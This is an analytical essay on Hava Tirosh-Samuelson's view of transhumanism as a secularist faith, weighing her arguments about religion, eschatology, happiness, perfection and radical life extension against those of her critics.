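# Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's reading of transhumanism as a secularist faith

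## What is transhumanism, and how did Tirosh-Samuelson come to study it?

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought at Arizona State University (ASU), argues that transhumanism is a secularist faith. In her view, it turns old religious hopes, above all the hope of escaping death, into engineering goals, and it attributes to technology the power to save that believers attribute to God. She also argues that the hopes themselves are misguided.

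Tirosh-Samuelson made her fullest case for the first claim in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012). The second appears in her lectures, essays and interviews from 2007 on. She often makes the two claims together, but neither entails the other. A person could think that transhumanism works like a religion and welcome it, or think that it is entirely secular and a mistake.

### The movement and its vocabulary

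Transhumanism is a movement whose members believe it is possible and desirable to overcome human biological limits through technology. Tirosh-Samuelson works from a longer definition by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998. Bostrom says this should be done through applied reason, especially by developing technologies that would end ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities, and he wants these technologies to be widely available. In 2012 Tirosh-Samuelson put the movement at about 5,000 people worldwide. She credits its name to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word in 1957 and had earlier written of a "religion without revelation".

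Transhumanists think enhancement might eventually produce posthumans, future beings whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. The word "transhuman" is looser, as Tirosh-Samuelson notes in her 2011 survey of the movement, Metanexus' *H-: Engaging Transhumanism*. Some writers use it for a person partway to the posthuman, already altered by drugs, implants or genetic engineering. Others use it for an ordinary person who supports the project. Under Bostrom's definition, anyone who believes in the project is a transhumanist, even without an implant.

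The rest of the vocabulary comes from the study of religion. Eschatology is teaching about the end of the present order and the final destiny of humanity. One example is the Jewish expectation of a messianic age, accompanied by the resurrection of the dead. Scholars call an eschatology apocalyptic when its believers feel estranged from a corrupt present and expect a sudden break with it. Salvation is deliverance from the basic ills of the human condition, above all death. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters holds that only divine grace can bring it.

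Whether a movement without a god can be a religion depends on how religion is defined. Functional definitions are based on what a system does for its adherents. Gregory Jordan, a transhumanist, used one in 2006 when he observed that transhumanism gives people direction, purpose and something greater than their present condition. Substantive definitions are based on what adherents believe in, usually something supernatural. A writer in The New Atlantis used one to conclude that transhumanism is not a religion, because biblical religion is about a God who created the world and has expectations of people, and most transhumanists recognise no such God. The two writers could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether transhumanism is a religion. Jordan wanted fellow transhumanists to adopt the label, so he, at least, did not consider it a criticism.

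### Two distinctions

Tirosh-Samuelson first distinguishes between two groups of writers to clear up a confusion. Both groups look forward to a posthuman age, but they hardly talk to each other.

Cultural posthumanists are mostly philosophers, artists and literary critics. They hold that the "Man" of Western humanism, rational and set above the rest of nature, has served women, colonised peoples and animals badly, and they want a successor. Donna Haraway's *Cyborg Manifesto* (1985) was a leading inspiration. It made the cyborg, half organism and half machine, a figure of liberation. Technological posthumanists are engineers and computer scientists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. They expect machines to overtake humans after the Singularity, a predicted point when machines begin to improve themselves and change becomes explosive. In 1999, Moravec forecast that humans would cease to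 be the most intelligent beings on Earth before the end of the twenty-first century.

As Tirosh-Samuelson reads them, both groups deny that there is a fixed human nature, welcome the blurring of the line between people and machines, and seek the end of the embodied human. They disagree about the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century project of improving life through reason. The engineers want more of it, while the cultural critics think it rested on bad metaphysics and did social harm. She also finds the cultural group secular in outlook and the technological group "rife with religious motifs", so her thesis about faith concerns the engineers.

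The common ground seems narrower than Tirosh-Samuelson suggests. She herself says that Haraway wanted a new understanding of human embodiment, which is hard to reconcile with hoping to be rid of bodies. The split over the Enlightenment is more useful because it clarifies a disagreement about what transhumanism is. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology records two readings of transhumanism, as a symptom of humanism's exhaustion and as "humanism on steroids". The engineers fit the second reading in Tirosh-Samuelson's scheme.

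She also distinguishes, within transhumanism, between enhancement in the present and cyber-immortality in the future. Enhancement includes stem-cell therapy, embryo selection, memory drugs and neural implants. It may lead to radical life extension, the slowing or reversing of ageing so that the body lives far beyond the present human span. Cyber-immortality means surviving death by having one's mind copied into a computer. In Kurzweil's scenario, technicians scan a brain, capture its salient details and re-create its state on a much more powerful machine. He expected this to become feasible around the late 2030s. He concedes that the copy would not be strictly immortal, since information lasts only while it stays relevant and accessible.

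Tirosh-Samuelson calls the enhancement strand "straightforwardly secular", a continuation of nineteenth-century naturalism and utilitarianism. She calls the mentality of the cyber-immortality strand apocalyptic and its orientation eschatological.

Others had drawn similar distinctions. In her Metanexus lecture *Facing the Challenges of Transhumanism* (2007), Tirosh-Samuelson reports that the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby separated an Enlightenment strand of transhumanism from a Romantic one. She comments that it is hard to criticise transhumanists so long as they merely want progress and less suffering. In 2009 the theologian Philip Hefner distinguished lower-case transhumanism, the everyday use of biotechnology, from upper-case Transhumanism, the dream of transforming the species. Tirosh-Samuelson adds that the distinction also divides the secular from the religious.

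Tirosh-Samuelson's view of enhancement as secular leaves much of what transhumanists want outside the "secularist faith", including the anti-ageing programme of Aubrey de Grey, perhaps the movement's best-known advocate of longer life. She classed his programme as enhancement in 2012. Yet in the 2007 lecture she had described it as a protest against the reality of death, and salvation is supposed to deal with death.

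### From premodern happiness to transhumanism

Tirosh-Samuelson took her doctorate in Jewish philosophy and Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1978, according to the biographical note to her conference paper in *The Transhumanist Project*. Her first book (1991) was a study of Rabbi David ben Judah Messer Leon. Her most relevant book here is *Happiness in Premodern Judaism* (2003), on virtue, knowledge and well-being. Its background is the Greek idea that happiness is an objective condition of flourishing, which a person reaches by cultivating virtue and reason. Jewish, Muslim and Christian thinkers later adopted and reworked this idea. After writing that book, she would naturally have been interested when engineers began to promise happiness through technology.

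In ASU News' *Events focus attention on ‘transhumanism’ definitions*, Tirosh-Samuelson also traced her interest to the dialogue of science and religion, which she regards as "intertwining cultural forces" rather than enemies. Transhumanism let her and her colleagues study science, technology and religion together in a single topic. In ASU News' *Beyond human*, speaking as a humanist, she says that mind and body depend on each other and calls the wish to do away with biological existence highly problematic. In an interview with Peters, Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 6. Jewish?* (2023), she says that she offers her own understanding of Judaism and that other Jews might be more open to transhumanism.

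### The Arizona project and the book

In 2004 Tirosh-Samuelson and several colleagues at ASU started a faculty seminar called "Being Human". The seminar led to a successful application to host the Templeton Research Lectures for 2006–2009, funded by the John Templeton Foundation and the Metanexus Institute, a think tank that sponsors interdisciplinary work.

The plan, Metanexus' *Facing the Challenges of Transhumanism*, gave each year a theme. The first three were human nature, social and legal implications, and the environment, and the fourth was "Transhumanism as Secularized Eschatology". The core of the 2012 thesis was therefore there at the start, as a framework the group proposed to explore. Grant applications work this way, so this does not count against the thesis, but it does mean that she set out looking for eschatology.

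The applicants also listed Bostrom and two other advocates, Eric Drexler and Gregory Stock, among possible visiting fellows. The first year's fellowships instead went to Tooby and Leda Cosmides, evolutionary psychologists who doubt that engineers should tinker with an evolved mind, and the second year's went to Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz of ASU. Transhumanists still spoke at the project, and IEET's list of its recorded talks, *Happiness, Virtue, and Transcendance in a Neurotechological Future* (2008), includes one by James Hughes, a sociologist and prominent member of the movement.

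Sources disagree about when the first workshop took place because a footnote in Tirosh-Samuelson's 2011 essay misdates a later one. The first workshop, on the concept of human nature, took place on 16 April 2007, with Tooby among the speakers. The workshop that produced the critics' papers took place on 24–25 April 2008, the date Tirosh-Samuelson gives in her 2008 introduction to them. The footnote gives the year as 2007, but in her lecture of June 2007 she names the workshop's five speakers as guests still to come in the project's second year.

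The five speakers of 2008 were the philosopher Don Ihde, the social theorist Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the literary critic Katherine Hayles, the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering, and Peters. Tirosh-Samuelson edited their papers as a June 2008 special issue of *The Global Spiral*, the online journal of Metanexus. The introduction to Metanexus' later book, *Humans Plus or Minus*, describes the issue as "uniformly critical" and reports that it went viral. Some transhumanists felt the critics had misrepresented them, and they answered in February 2009 in a second special issue, guest-edited by Natasha Vita-More.

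Gregory Hansell and William Grassie drew on both issues for *H+/-: Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2011), a collection of sixteen essays. ASU News' *Transhumanism project spawns new works* traces the book to the 2008 workshop, but only the critics' essays trace back to it. The editors partly reversed the original order by placing advocates before most of the critics, but they put Tirosh-Samuelson's essay first, as a historical overview. It is a curious choice for an overview, since she ends the essay by calling the transhumanist project misguided.

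### What changed between 2008 and 2011

Two quite different essays are titled "Engaging Transhumanism". The first, Metanexus' *Engaging Transhumanism*, introduces the June 2008 issue, and more than half of it summarises the five contributors' work. Tirosh-Samuelson relies heavily on one book, Simon Young's *Designer Evolution*, for transhumanist doctrine. She also complains that transhumanists brush off their critics with "clever, but not very substantive, arguments". She writes only briefly about religion, calling the transhumanist scenario "decidedly secular", with no room for a God who creates the world and judges human deeds. At the end she asks whether transhumanism might be an ideology, a philosophy "or even a religion (albeit loosely defined)", but she does not answer the question.

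The 2011 essay is much longer than the 2008 text, but much of the added material is older. Tirosh-Samuelson took the passages on happiness, ageing and cyber-immortality largely from her 2007 lecture, often word for word. The history of transhumanism is mostly new, and runs from Huxley and two fellow scientists, J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal, in the 1920s through science fiction to the World Transhumanist Association. She also considers how transhumanists could reply to the evolutionary psychologists, by arguing that if humanity has evolved, there is no reason to stop the process now.

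She softened some of her judgments, calling the description of humans as software-based "offensive" in 2007 but "quite problematic" in 2011. She also became harsher on other points, calling the indefinite postponement of death "the highest form of human hubris" from the standpoint of Jewish tradition. Her notes cite none of the replies in the February 2009 issue, although the same book reprints essays from it.

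The treatment of religion changes most. In the 2011 Metanexus essay, Tirosh-Samuelson writes that scholars have begun to see a "strong religious dimension" in the transhumanist vision of heaven on earth followed by posthuman immortality. She still calls the movement secular, rationalist and individualistic, and she does not explain how the two descriptions fit together. The 2007 lecture already had a section on the eschatology of cybernetic immortality, but in 2011 she still presents the religious reading as an observation by other scholars.

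On 9 April 2012 she and colleagues held another workshop at ASU, on innovation, secularization and eschatology. The organisers' programme, in the Center for the Study of Religion and Conflict's *Templeton Research Lectures*, describes transhumanism as fundamentally an eschatological narrative, with the word "religious" added in brackets with a question mark. Three of the talks became articles in the December 2012 issue of *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, wrote on video games, Hughes on the politics of transhumanism and its millennial imagination, and the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner on the Singularity and the Rapture, when some evangelical Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. Tirosh-Samuelson's own essay opened the set, and in it she was more definite than the programme: "By all measures, then, transhumanism functions as a religion,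 albeit a secularized one".

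## Why does she call transhumanism a secularist faith?

Tirosh-Samuelson describes transhumanists' secularist faith as a hybrid of the religious and the secular. An atheist can hold such a faith, and she knows that many transhumanists are atheists. Her 2012 argument for the label has five steps, though she does not number them.

1. **Origin.** Julian Huxley offered his "evolutionary humanism" as a religion without revelation. His friends J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal had a similar faith in science.
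2. **Shared features.** Like believers in the traditional religions, transhumanists pursue perfection, expect the future to be better than the past, seek transcendence and look forward to a final end.
3. **Classification.** Transhumanism resembles a New Religious Movement, the term in religious studies for recent religious groups outside the established traditions. Ray Kurzweil is its charismatic leader.
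4. **Testimony.** Some transhumanists call for a transhumanist religion or treat the churches as competitors.
5. **Setting.** Religion has regained a public role that secularization was expected to end, and a hybrid of the religious and the secular suits such a "postsecular" time.

No single step proves the conclusion, and she does not say how much each is supposed to contribute.

### Huxley, Haldane and Bernal

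Huxley published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927. He rejected supernatural explanations but kept words such as "destiny" and "the sacred", and Tirosh-Samuelson describes his outlook as pantheistic. He thought humanity's task was to realise the potential of the human mind and take control of evolution. For him this included eugenics, and he served as president of the Eugenics Society.

Haldane and Bernal, both members of the Communist Party of Great Britain, are weaker examples. Haldane's speculations about joining humans to machines had, she writes, a "quasi-religious quality". He did turn to Hinduism, but only after he lost faith in Communism in the mid-1950s. Bernal stayed a communist all his life and foresaw a mechanical man who would break with organic evolution. She describes his faith in science as secularized religious devotion, but this assumes what she needs to show, since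 he may just have had too much confidence in science.

Huxley is better evidence because he used the word "religion" himself, but he did so thirty years before 1957, when she says he coined "transhumanism". (Sorgner (2025), in *Religion, Politics, and Original, Classic, and Euro-Transhumanism*, dates the coinage to 1951.) According to an essay from the Arizona project on Metanexus, the new word was another name for the old idea. If so, the gap matters little.

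The bigger problem is that a movement's origin does not determine what it is now. Harvard trained ministers in its early days, but nobody would classify it by that today. Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association 71 years after Huxley's book. Tirosh-Samuelson says that Huxley's call to guide human development is still the movement's core belief, but a thoroughly secular person could share that belief. She would have to show that later transhumanists also inherited his reverence, and she concedes "significant differences" between him and them. The history does at least show that a person can hold these hopes religiously without believing in a personal God.

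### Which features make a religion?

Tirosh-Samuelson begins her comparison with a standard list of religious features from an encyclopedia of religion. It includes gods, a distinction between sacred and profane, ritual, a moral code, religious feelings, prayer, a worldview, a way of life based on that worldview, and a group that shares them. She then sets the list aside and names other features, such as perfection, progress and transcendence.

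Gregory Jordan had used the same list, from the same encyclopedia article, and he did apply it. In *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion* (2006), he found that transhumanism "little resembles a prototypical religion". He found no sacred objects, ritual acts, divinely sanctioned morality or prayer, and only the loosest form of society. He was more hopeful about religious feeling and a common worldview, but his findings are still hard to reconcile with her conclusion that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures".

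Ritual is the easiest item to check, because she predicted that transhumanism would "eventually" develop its own. Little evidence of this has appeared since. Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, ask whether video conferencing might be a nascent transhumanist ritual, a way of leaving the body behind, but it is also ordinary office practice. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, is a better candidate. But Jordan considered it in 2006 and called it a distinctive practice, "not a ritual or even a rite of passage".

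The features she chose do fit many transhumanists. Metanexus' *Toward a Transhumanist Theology* similarly observes that transhumanists are mostly atheists and materialists who nonetheless pursue immortality, bliss and perfection. But the same features fit many other movements. Communists wanted to remake human beings and abolish poverty, believed that history was moving towards something better, and expected to reach a final condition without God's help. Tirosh-Samuelson herself says that Huxley's religion had much in common with Communism. Other writers have called environmentalism a secular faith.

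She could accept all this, since some scholars call Communism a political religion. But then we learn little about transhumanism in particular from the label. Her case would be stronger if it relied on what transhumanists promise about death. Communists promised a classless society to people who would mostly die before it arrived, whereas Kurzweil offers survival to the individual, which is a common offer in religions but a rare one in political ideologies. Relying on this would narrow her argument, because it would not cover memory drugs or embryo selection, which are not offered as ways to avoid death.

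She also cites the philosopher Patrick Hopkins for the remark that transhumanism could be seen as "religious, if not a religion". In *Transcending the Animal*, Hopkins (2005) says this holds only on one fairly broad definition, and he means that some people may use biotechnology to seek God, as others use prayer. He does see a kinship between believers and transhumanists, because both are dissatisfied with the idea that humans are merely clever, mortal animals, which some secular humanists accept. But he says that if passion and religious vocabulary were enough to make something a religion, nobody could distinguish a Christian from a Red Sox fan, and he concludes that transhumanism is "not best understood" as a religion.

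The objection in The New Atlantis goes further. Charles T. Rubin almost certainly wrote it. Commenters address the writer as Charles, he mentions his earlier writing on environmentalism, a subject on which Rubin had published, and First Things' *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity* (2009) names Rubin as a founder of The New Atlantis's blog on such topics. He argues that people see a religion in transhumanism because they have a "pretty degraded conception" of religion. By that reasoning, they might as well serve Coke in place of red wine because both are dark and drinkable. He says believers and transhumanists admire different qualities because they want different things. In his view, the Bible teaches humility, while transhumanism is "all about pride".

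Rubin was answering the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had called Christianity and Islam transhumanist at base. But his objection also applies to Tirosh-Samuelson, because she says transhumanism differs from traditional religions mainly in its methods of transcendence. Her best answer is that Rubin considers only biblical religion, and his test would exclude much of Buddhism. Rubin also concedes that transhumanism could count as a religion if "religion" meant a strongly held guide to life that depends on faith.

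That answer does not address his point about humility. Tirosh-Samuelson can hardly dismiss the point, since in 2011 she condemned the indefinite postponement of death as hubris. If transhumanism's fault is hubris, it differs from Judaism in more than its methods.

### Kurzweil and the New Religious Movements

Tirosh-Samuelson takes the comparison with New Religious Movements from Amarnath Amarasingam, who argued in 2008 that futurology is one. As she quotes him, such movements serve the needs of individual members, claim esoteric knowledge and offer a direct, transfiguring experience. They are loosely organised and lack a systematic orientation to the wider society. Almost all have a charismatic leader, and they risk falling apart when the leader dies or is discredited. She says that transhumanism has these features, "especially the more futuristic aspect", and that Kurzweil cultivates a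 personal cult as any other guru does.

Some of this fits, since transhumanists are loosely organised and Kurzweil has a devoted readership. But he published his supposedly esoteric knowledge in popular books, and she does not cite any transhumanist who has had a transfiguring experience. Transhumanists also do not seem indifferent to the wider society, since she reports that two enthusiasts at the National Science Foundation, a US government funding agency, helped direct money to human enhancement.

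Kurzweil's leadership is also doubtful. A reply to Ted Peters on Metanexus objects that Kurzweil's ideas are his own and that no detailed position can represent the whole movement. Jordan did not expect a transhumanist religion to have a revered founder, because its followers would hope to surpass present-day humans and so could not take one as their model.

The Terasem Movement Transreligion fits the description better. According to *Is Transhumanism a Religion?* (Bishop, 2021), it urges people to take direction from its "Founders", who are "inspired from the future age of cyber-resurrection". But Terasem calls itself a religion, so its example shows only that transhumanists can start one, which doesn't establish that transhumanism itself is a religion.

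Horváth and Lovász raise a different objection. Tirosh-Samuelson quotes with approval Robert Geraci, who calls visions like Kurzweil's a "technoreligion for the masses". Horváth and Lovász argue that if New Religious Movements are esoteric, elitist and exclusionary, a religion for the masses cannot be one, because it has to appeal to everybody. This doesn't seem to follow, since a group can claim secret knowledge and still try to recruit the whole world, as Scientologists do.

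They also say that she classifies the entire movement this way, but they overlook her word "especially". However, although Tirosh-Samuelson had set the enhancement strand aside as secular, she concludes without qualification that transhumanism functions as a religion. Her evidence supports that conclusion for cyber-immortality at most.

### The transhumanist witnesses

Jordan is the source who most explicitly supports her reading. He wanted transhumanists to develop religions, and he thought that their movement "could easily be analyzed as one". But he supports her reading less than he appears to. She quotes his remark about direction and purpose, which he took from the *Transhumanist FAQ*, where the sentence begins "While not a religion".

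Jordan also denied that the resemblance came about "phylogenetically or by hybridization". He thought transhumanists and religious believers were responding to the same human longings, and that transhumanists had not borrowed from religion. Tirosh-Samuelson reports his point about longings but does not mention that it competes with her thesis. If Jordan is right, transhumanists have not secularized anything, but share a wish not to die with the people who wrote the scriptures.

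To answer him, she needs evidence that transhumanist ideas descend from religious ones, and she offers some in Kurzweil's case. She draws on Michael Zimmerman, who traces Kurzweil's vision to the philosopher Hegel. Hegel reworked the Christian doctrine of the Incarnation into a history in which spirit becomes conscious of itself through humanity. Kurzweil similarly expects the cosmos to become conscious of itself through humans and their machines.

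She also compares Kurzweil with Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Orthodox thinker who wanted to raise the dead by scientific means. She calls Fedorov Greek, but he was Russian. She admits that Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology, so she shows a parallel between them but gives no evidence of borrowing. Jordan's explanation would explain the parallel just as well.

Her other main source is William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist who predicts that technological immortality "will put religions largely out of business". He imagines fanatics breaking into archives of stored minds to erase them, a crime he calls "infocide", though Horváth and Lovász suspect some irony. His prediction that transhumanism will compete with religion is poor evidence that it is one, since a hospital can also draw patients away from a healing shrine without being a shrine itself.

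Tirosh-Samuelson connects the rivalry to both the secular and the religious sides of transhumanism. Early in the article she says it adds to the perception that transhumanism is secular, and later she calls Bainbridge an evangelist. Dağ and Sylla (2026) combine the two sides in the subtitle of *Transhumanism*, where they call it "a religious movement opposing religion". Bainbridge's essay "Religion for a Galactic Civilization" is better evidence of the religious side, because there he does propose a religion. But it dates from 1982, sixteen years before the World Transhumanist Association existed.

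She also mistakenly calls Bainbridge the "designer and maker" of World of Warcraft, an online game in which, as he sees it, characters live forever. Blizzard Entertainment made the game, and Bainbridge studied it as a sociologist. The mistake matters because she presents the game as a world where his own prescription for transcendence comes true. Players' characters come back to life in many games, usually so that people will keep playing.

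Jordan and Bainbridge also speak for a minority of transhumanists. *Transhumanism and religion*, a study that draws on four surveys of the association's members between 1998 and 2012, found that most were secular. When the transhumanist Giulio Prisco published an article called "Yes, I am a believer", it drew "a hornets' nest of online criticism", according to the blog post *Super technology and a possible renaissance of religion* (2012). None of this refutes a functional claim, since people can be wrong about the part a belief plays in their lives, but that applies to Jordan and Bainbridge as well as to the secular majority.

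### The postsecular setting

Tirosh-Samuelson takes the idea of the postsecular from the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Charles Taylor. Habermas observed that religion had returned to public debate, even in countries that considered themselves secular, although many twentieth-century social scientists had expected it to decline as societies modernized. Taylor foresaw a time when more people would challenge the story of secularization and a new age of religious searching would begin. Tirosh-Samuelson argues that transhumanism suits this moment. Transhumanists keep the Enlightenment's trust in reason but "re-enchant" the secular world by expecting technology to save them.

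Later writers have said similar things. Latzer, in *Digitalization, AI and the rise of techno-religion*, argues that digitalization re-enchants societies and gives rise to a techno-religion shaped by transhumanism. Cannon (2014), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, writes that Kurzweil was already a successful inventor but became widely known as a thinker only after he began using religious language, as in the title *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. That supports her explanation of why such ideas spread, though Kurzweil may just have been good at choosing titles that attract readers.

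The postsecular setting does little to support classifying transhumanism as a secularist faith, because a postsecular society still contains plenty of secular movements. The dates also fit poorly, since Huxley proposed his hybrid in 1927, long before the postsecular period that is supposed to suit it.

Habermas is also an odd choice to support her reading. As she explains, he wants secular citizens to listen to religious traditions when they debate biotechnology, and he criticises enhancement as "liberal eugenics". That makes transhumanists a target of his criticism. Taylor's account of the secular age fits many of them better than his account of what comes after it. He calls an age secular when people can conceive of having no goals beyond human flourishing, and the longer, healthier lives transhumanists seek are part of that flourishing.

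### A faith or an ideology?

The philosopher Boris Rähme prefers to call transhumanism a secular ideology rather than a religion, because most transhumanist writing posits nothing supernatural. In *Is transhumanism a religion?* (2021), he distinguishes moderate from "profuse" transhumanism. As Horváth and Lovász quote him, moderates approve of existing enhancement technologies, want more of them and take a long view of human-made evolution. Profuse transhumanists speculate about hypothetical technologies and their effects on hypothetical people.

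His distinction is close to her own division between enhancement and cyber-immortality, so they disagree less about the facts than about what to call transhumanism as a whole. Her simplest reply is to reject his definition of religion. Juozelis (2021) does this in *Religious Dimensions in Transhumanist and Posthumanist Philosophies of Science*, which sets aside belief in supernatural powers as a "trivial" notion of religion. But this reply raises the problem of the Red Sox fans again.

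She could instead argue that some transhumanists believe in something like the supernatural. In *The Machine in the Ghost*, Burdett and Leung maintain that people who hope to upload their minds treat the world of information as a kind of supernatural realm, often opposed to nature. But an uploaded mind would still depend on physical things, such as a computer and electricity.

Rähme's own definition of religion gives her a better argument. It requires a commitment to supernatural entities "or impersonal processes possessed of moral purpose", and Kurzweil seems to believe in such a process. In a passage that Jordan quotes, he describes evolution as moving "inexorably" towards, but never reaching, the infinite knowledge, beauty and love that monotheists ascribe to God. By that definition, Kurzweil's view is a good candidate for a religion, but de Grey's anti-ageing research is not.

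A reader can also accept that transhumanism resembles religion and still call it secular. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2017), a reference article, describes people who expect technology to bring about the perfected world that some Christians expect from the Second Coming, and it calls their belief a "secular framing". Tirosh-Samuelson's term "secularist faith" is compatible with this view, but her further claim that transhumanism is a New Religious Movement is not.

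Horváth and Lovász think that Tirosh-Samuelson and Rähme both neglect what adherents experience. They follow the psychologist William James, who looked for religion in individual experience before doctrine or institutions. James gave four marks of a mystical state: it defies description, seems to convey knowledge, soon passes, and comes over a person as if from outside. Horváth and Lovász cite a Mormon transhumanist who felt gratitude and fondness for the machines that kept her and her son alive during a difficult birth, and they suggest that her experience had all four marks. The passage they quote shows gratitude and dependence, but it is harder to find anything indescribable in it, or any new knowledge. Her religious feelings may also come from Mormonism rather than transhumanism.

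The complaint is fair, though the example is weak. Whether transhumanism functions as a religion depends on what it does for transhumanists, but Tirosh-Samuelson relies almost entirely on what the movement's best-known authors have written.

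## What does she find wrong with its hopes for perfection and salvation?

Tirosh-Samuelson worries most about the hopes of Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who forecast a final age in which minds no longer depend on biology. She also objects to more modest hopes, such as longer life and greater happiness. A few of her objections depend on Jewish belief, but a secular reader could share most of them.

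### The new age

Tirosh-Samuelson's account of transhumanist eschatology relies on Robert Geraci, who calls forecasts like Kurzweil's "Apocalyptic AI". As she presents his comparison, these forecasters, like ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers, are alienated from the present and expect a new age in which people will have purified bodies.

Kurzweil expects people who have moved their minds into computers to keep bodies of a sort, which they could change at will. They might appear as holograms, as figures in virtual reality or as swarms of tiny robots. Moravec goes further and forecasts that intelligent machines will look after humanity for a while, then tire of the job and spread through space to learn its secrets. They will turn the universe into an "extended thinking entity", and eventually only computation will remain.

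Tirosh-Samuelson notes a large difference from the ancient writers, who expected God to defeat evil. In Apocalyptic AI, evolution takes God's place, because natural selection will favour artificial minds over human ones. This difference seems to matter more than she allows. The God of the apocalypses rewards the righteous, but natural selection does not, and nobody in Moravec's universe gets justice. Sherbert (2025), in *Transhumanism, Religion, and Techno-Idolatry*, quotes a 2017 essay in which Tirosh-Samuelson identifies death, rather than evil, as an enemy for engineers to defeat.

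The parallel about alienation is also loose. Ancient apocalyptic writers typically thought the world would get worse until God intervened, whereas Kurzweil thinks it is getting better at an accelerating rate. He is dissatisfied with the human body, not with the age he lives in. The theologian Victoria Lorrimar makes the comparison more carefully in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, where she says that uploading scenarios and traditional eschatologies share an apocalyptic category but "differ markedly in content".

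Tirosh-Samuelson's historical comparisons make the forecasts look more religious. Zimmerman, who traces Kurzweil's vision to Hegel, concludes that the posthuman is a creature that has become divine, an idea he thinks traditional Christians cannot accept. Kurzweil also shares Fedorov's hope of raising the dead, and he speculated in a *Rolling Stone* interview about using technology to bring back his father.

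She also finds it paradoxical that transhumanists urge people to take control of evolution and free themselves from biology, yet forecast a future that technology will determine. A transhumanist could reply that people can still influence how soon and how safely the new age arrives. That is real freedom, but much less than transhumanists promise.

### Happiness without virtue

In her 2011 Metanexus essay, Tirosh-Samuelson describes the history of happiness as a decline from Aristotle's ideal of a life of reason and virtue. By the eighteenth century people equated happiness with feeling well, and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that pleasure was the only good. Today, in her account, people expect a pill to make them happy. She thinks transhumanists have inherited Bentham's view and treat happiness as something to be engineered, so they see no need for self-control or the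 formation of character.

She is most troubled by the prospect of technology that produces constant pleasant sensations. She argues that anxiety, insecurity and uncertainty are part of being human, and that without them there would have been no art or philosophy. She calls the alternative "childish shallowness". An atheist who admired Aristotle could make the same objection, because it doesn't depend on a Jewish premise.

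Her evidence that transhumanists see happiness as endless pleasant sensations is weak. She admits that the Transhumanist Declaration does not discuss happiness directly, so she infers their view from the writings of Max More, who founded the Extropy Institute. But More says his term "extropy" stands for everything that contributes to "our flourishing". He predicts that people will know themselves better, overcome their biases and thrive on change. "Flourishing" is a common translation of Aristotle's word for happiness, and she uses it that way in the same essay. More may be wrong about what technology can do, but he does not promise endless pleasant sensations.

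She could still object that More's people would get their good qualities from technology rather than by cultivating them. This is a better objection, because Aristotle held that practice is part of what makes a trait a virtue. It will not persuade someone who cares only whether people are patient, not how they became patient.

### Perfection as a direction

Tirosh-Samuelson is a perfectionist in the sense that she thinks people should strive towards an ideal. In her Patheos interview with Ted Peters, she calls perfection "asymptotic", after a curve that keeps approaching a line without reaching it. Her own ideal is to sustain what the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber called I-Thou relations, in which one treats another as a person, not a thing. People can't keep this up for long, so they always fall short. She thinks transhumanists' ideal is static and concerned with separate individuals because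 they think of humans as machines.

In the Metanexus essay, she argues that an ideal gives life direction, but that "disasters lurk" when people mistake it for a state they can bring about. She says she is speaking "as a Jew who is committed to the pursuit of the ideal", but she also bases the warning on the destructive history of utopias, so it does not depend on a Jewish premise. She admits that her "horror and disgust" at the transhumanist future may be a failure of imagination.

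But many people have reached an ideal without causing a disaster, as public health workers did when they eradicated smallpox. Utopias became murderous when their leaders were willing to sacrifice whoever stood in the way, and Tirosh-Samuelson would have to show that transhumanists are willing to do this. Moravec's calm about the end of humanity is some evidence that they are, but Aubrey de Grey's plan to repair ageing cells isn't.

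Some transhumanists share her view that the ideal is out of reach. Kurzweil thinks evolution will keep approaching God but never quite get there, and in her account, too, the ideal can be approached but not reached. More's principle of perpetual progress has no final state either.

She returned to the subject in the article *In Pursuit of Perfection: The Misguided Transhumanist Vision* (2018), from the 2017 Russell Research Conference in Berkeley. There, as Sherbert quotes her, she acknowledged that transhumanism is so diverse and changes so constantly that it is "hard to generalize about it". *Theology and Science*, which published the article, ran two short critical responses in the same issue. *The Technology of Holiness* (2018) applies the word "technology" to a religious ideal in its title. Gouw's *Optimistic Yet Disembodied* (2018) reuses her subtitle, and its title pairs the movement's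 optimism with its neglect of the body. Gouw later edited *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2022) with Peters and Brian Patrick Green. The book includes Tirosh-Samuelson's essay against transhumanism as a "false messianism".

### Does life need death?

De Grey calls ageing a "humanitarian crisis" and compares the body to a vintage car, which can run indefinitely if its owner keeps replacing the parts. In the Metanexus essay, Tirosh-Samuelson objects that a person is an organism, and organisms are born, mature, age and die. She thinks that people live more deeply when they know they will die, and that growing frail teaches compassion, acceptance and forgiveness.

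She also asks what anyone would do with 150 or 500 years, and fears it would be more shopping, entertainment, wars and boredom. One reply is that life is a blessing and needs no further purpose. She answers that many people already live without a purpose, and that their emptiness makes them destructive. This seems to be an argument for helping people find a purpose rather than against extending their lives.

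Her position is also hard to apply. She welcomes research that relieves Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, but treatments for the diseases of old age also tend to lengthen life. Enough of them would add up to the radical life extension she opposes, and she does not say where doctors should stop. In the Patheos interview she adds that the Earth can barely sustain its present population. That is a serious practical objection, but how strong it is depends on birth rates and resources.

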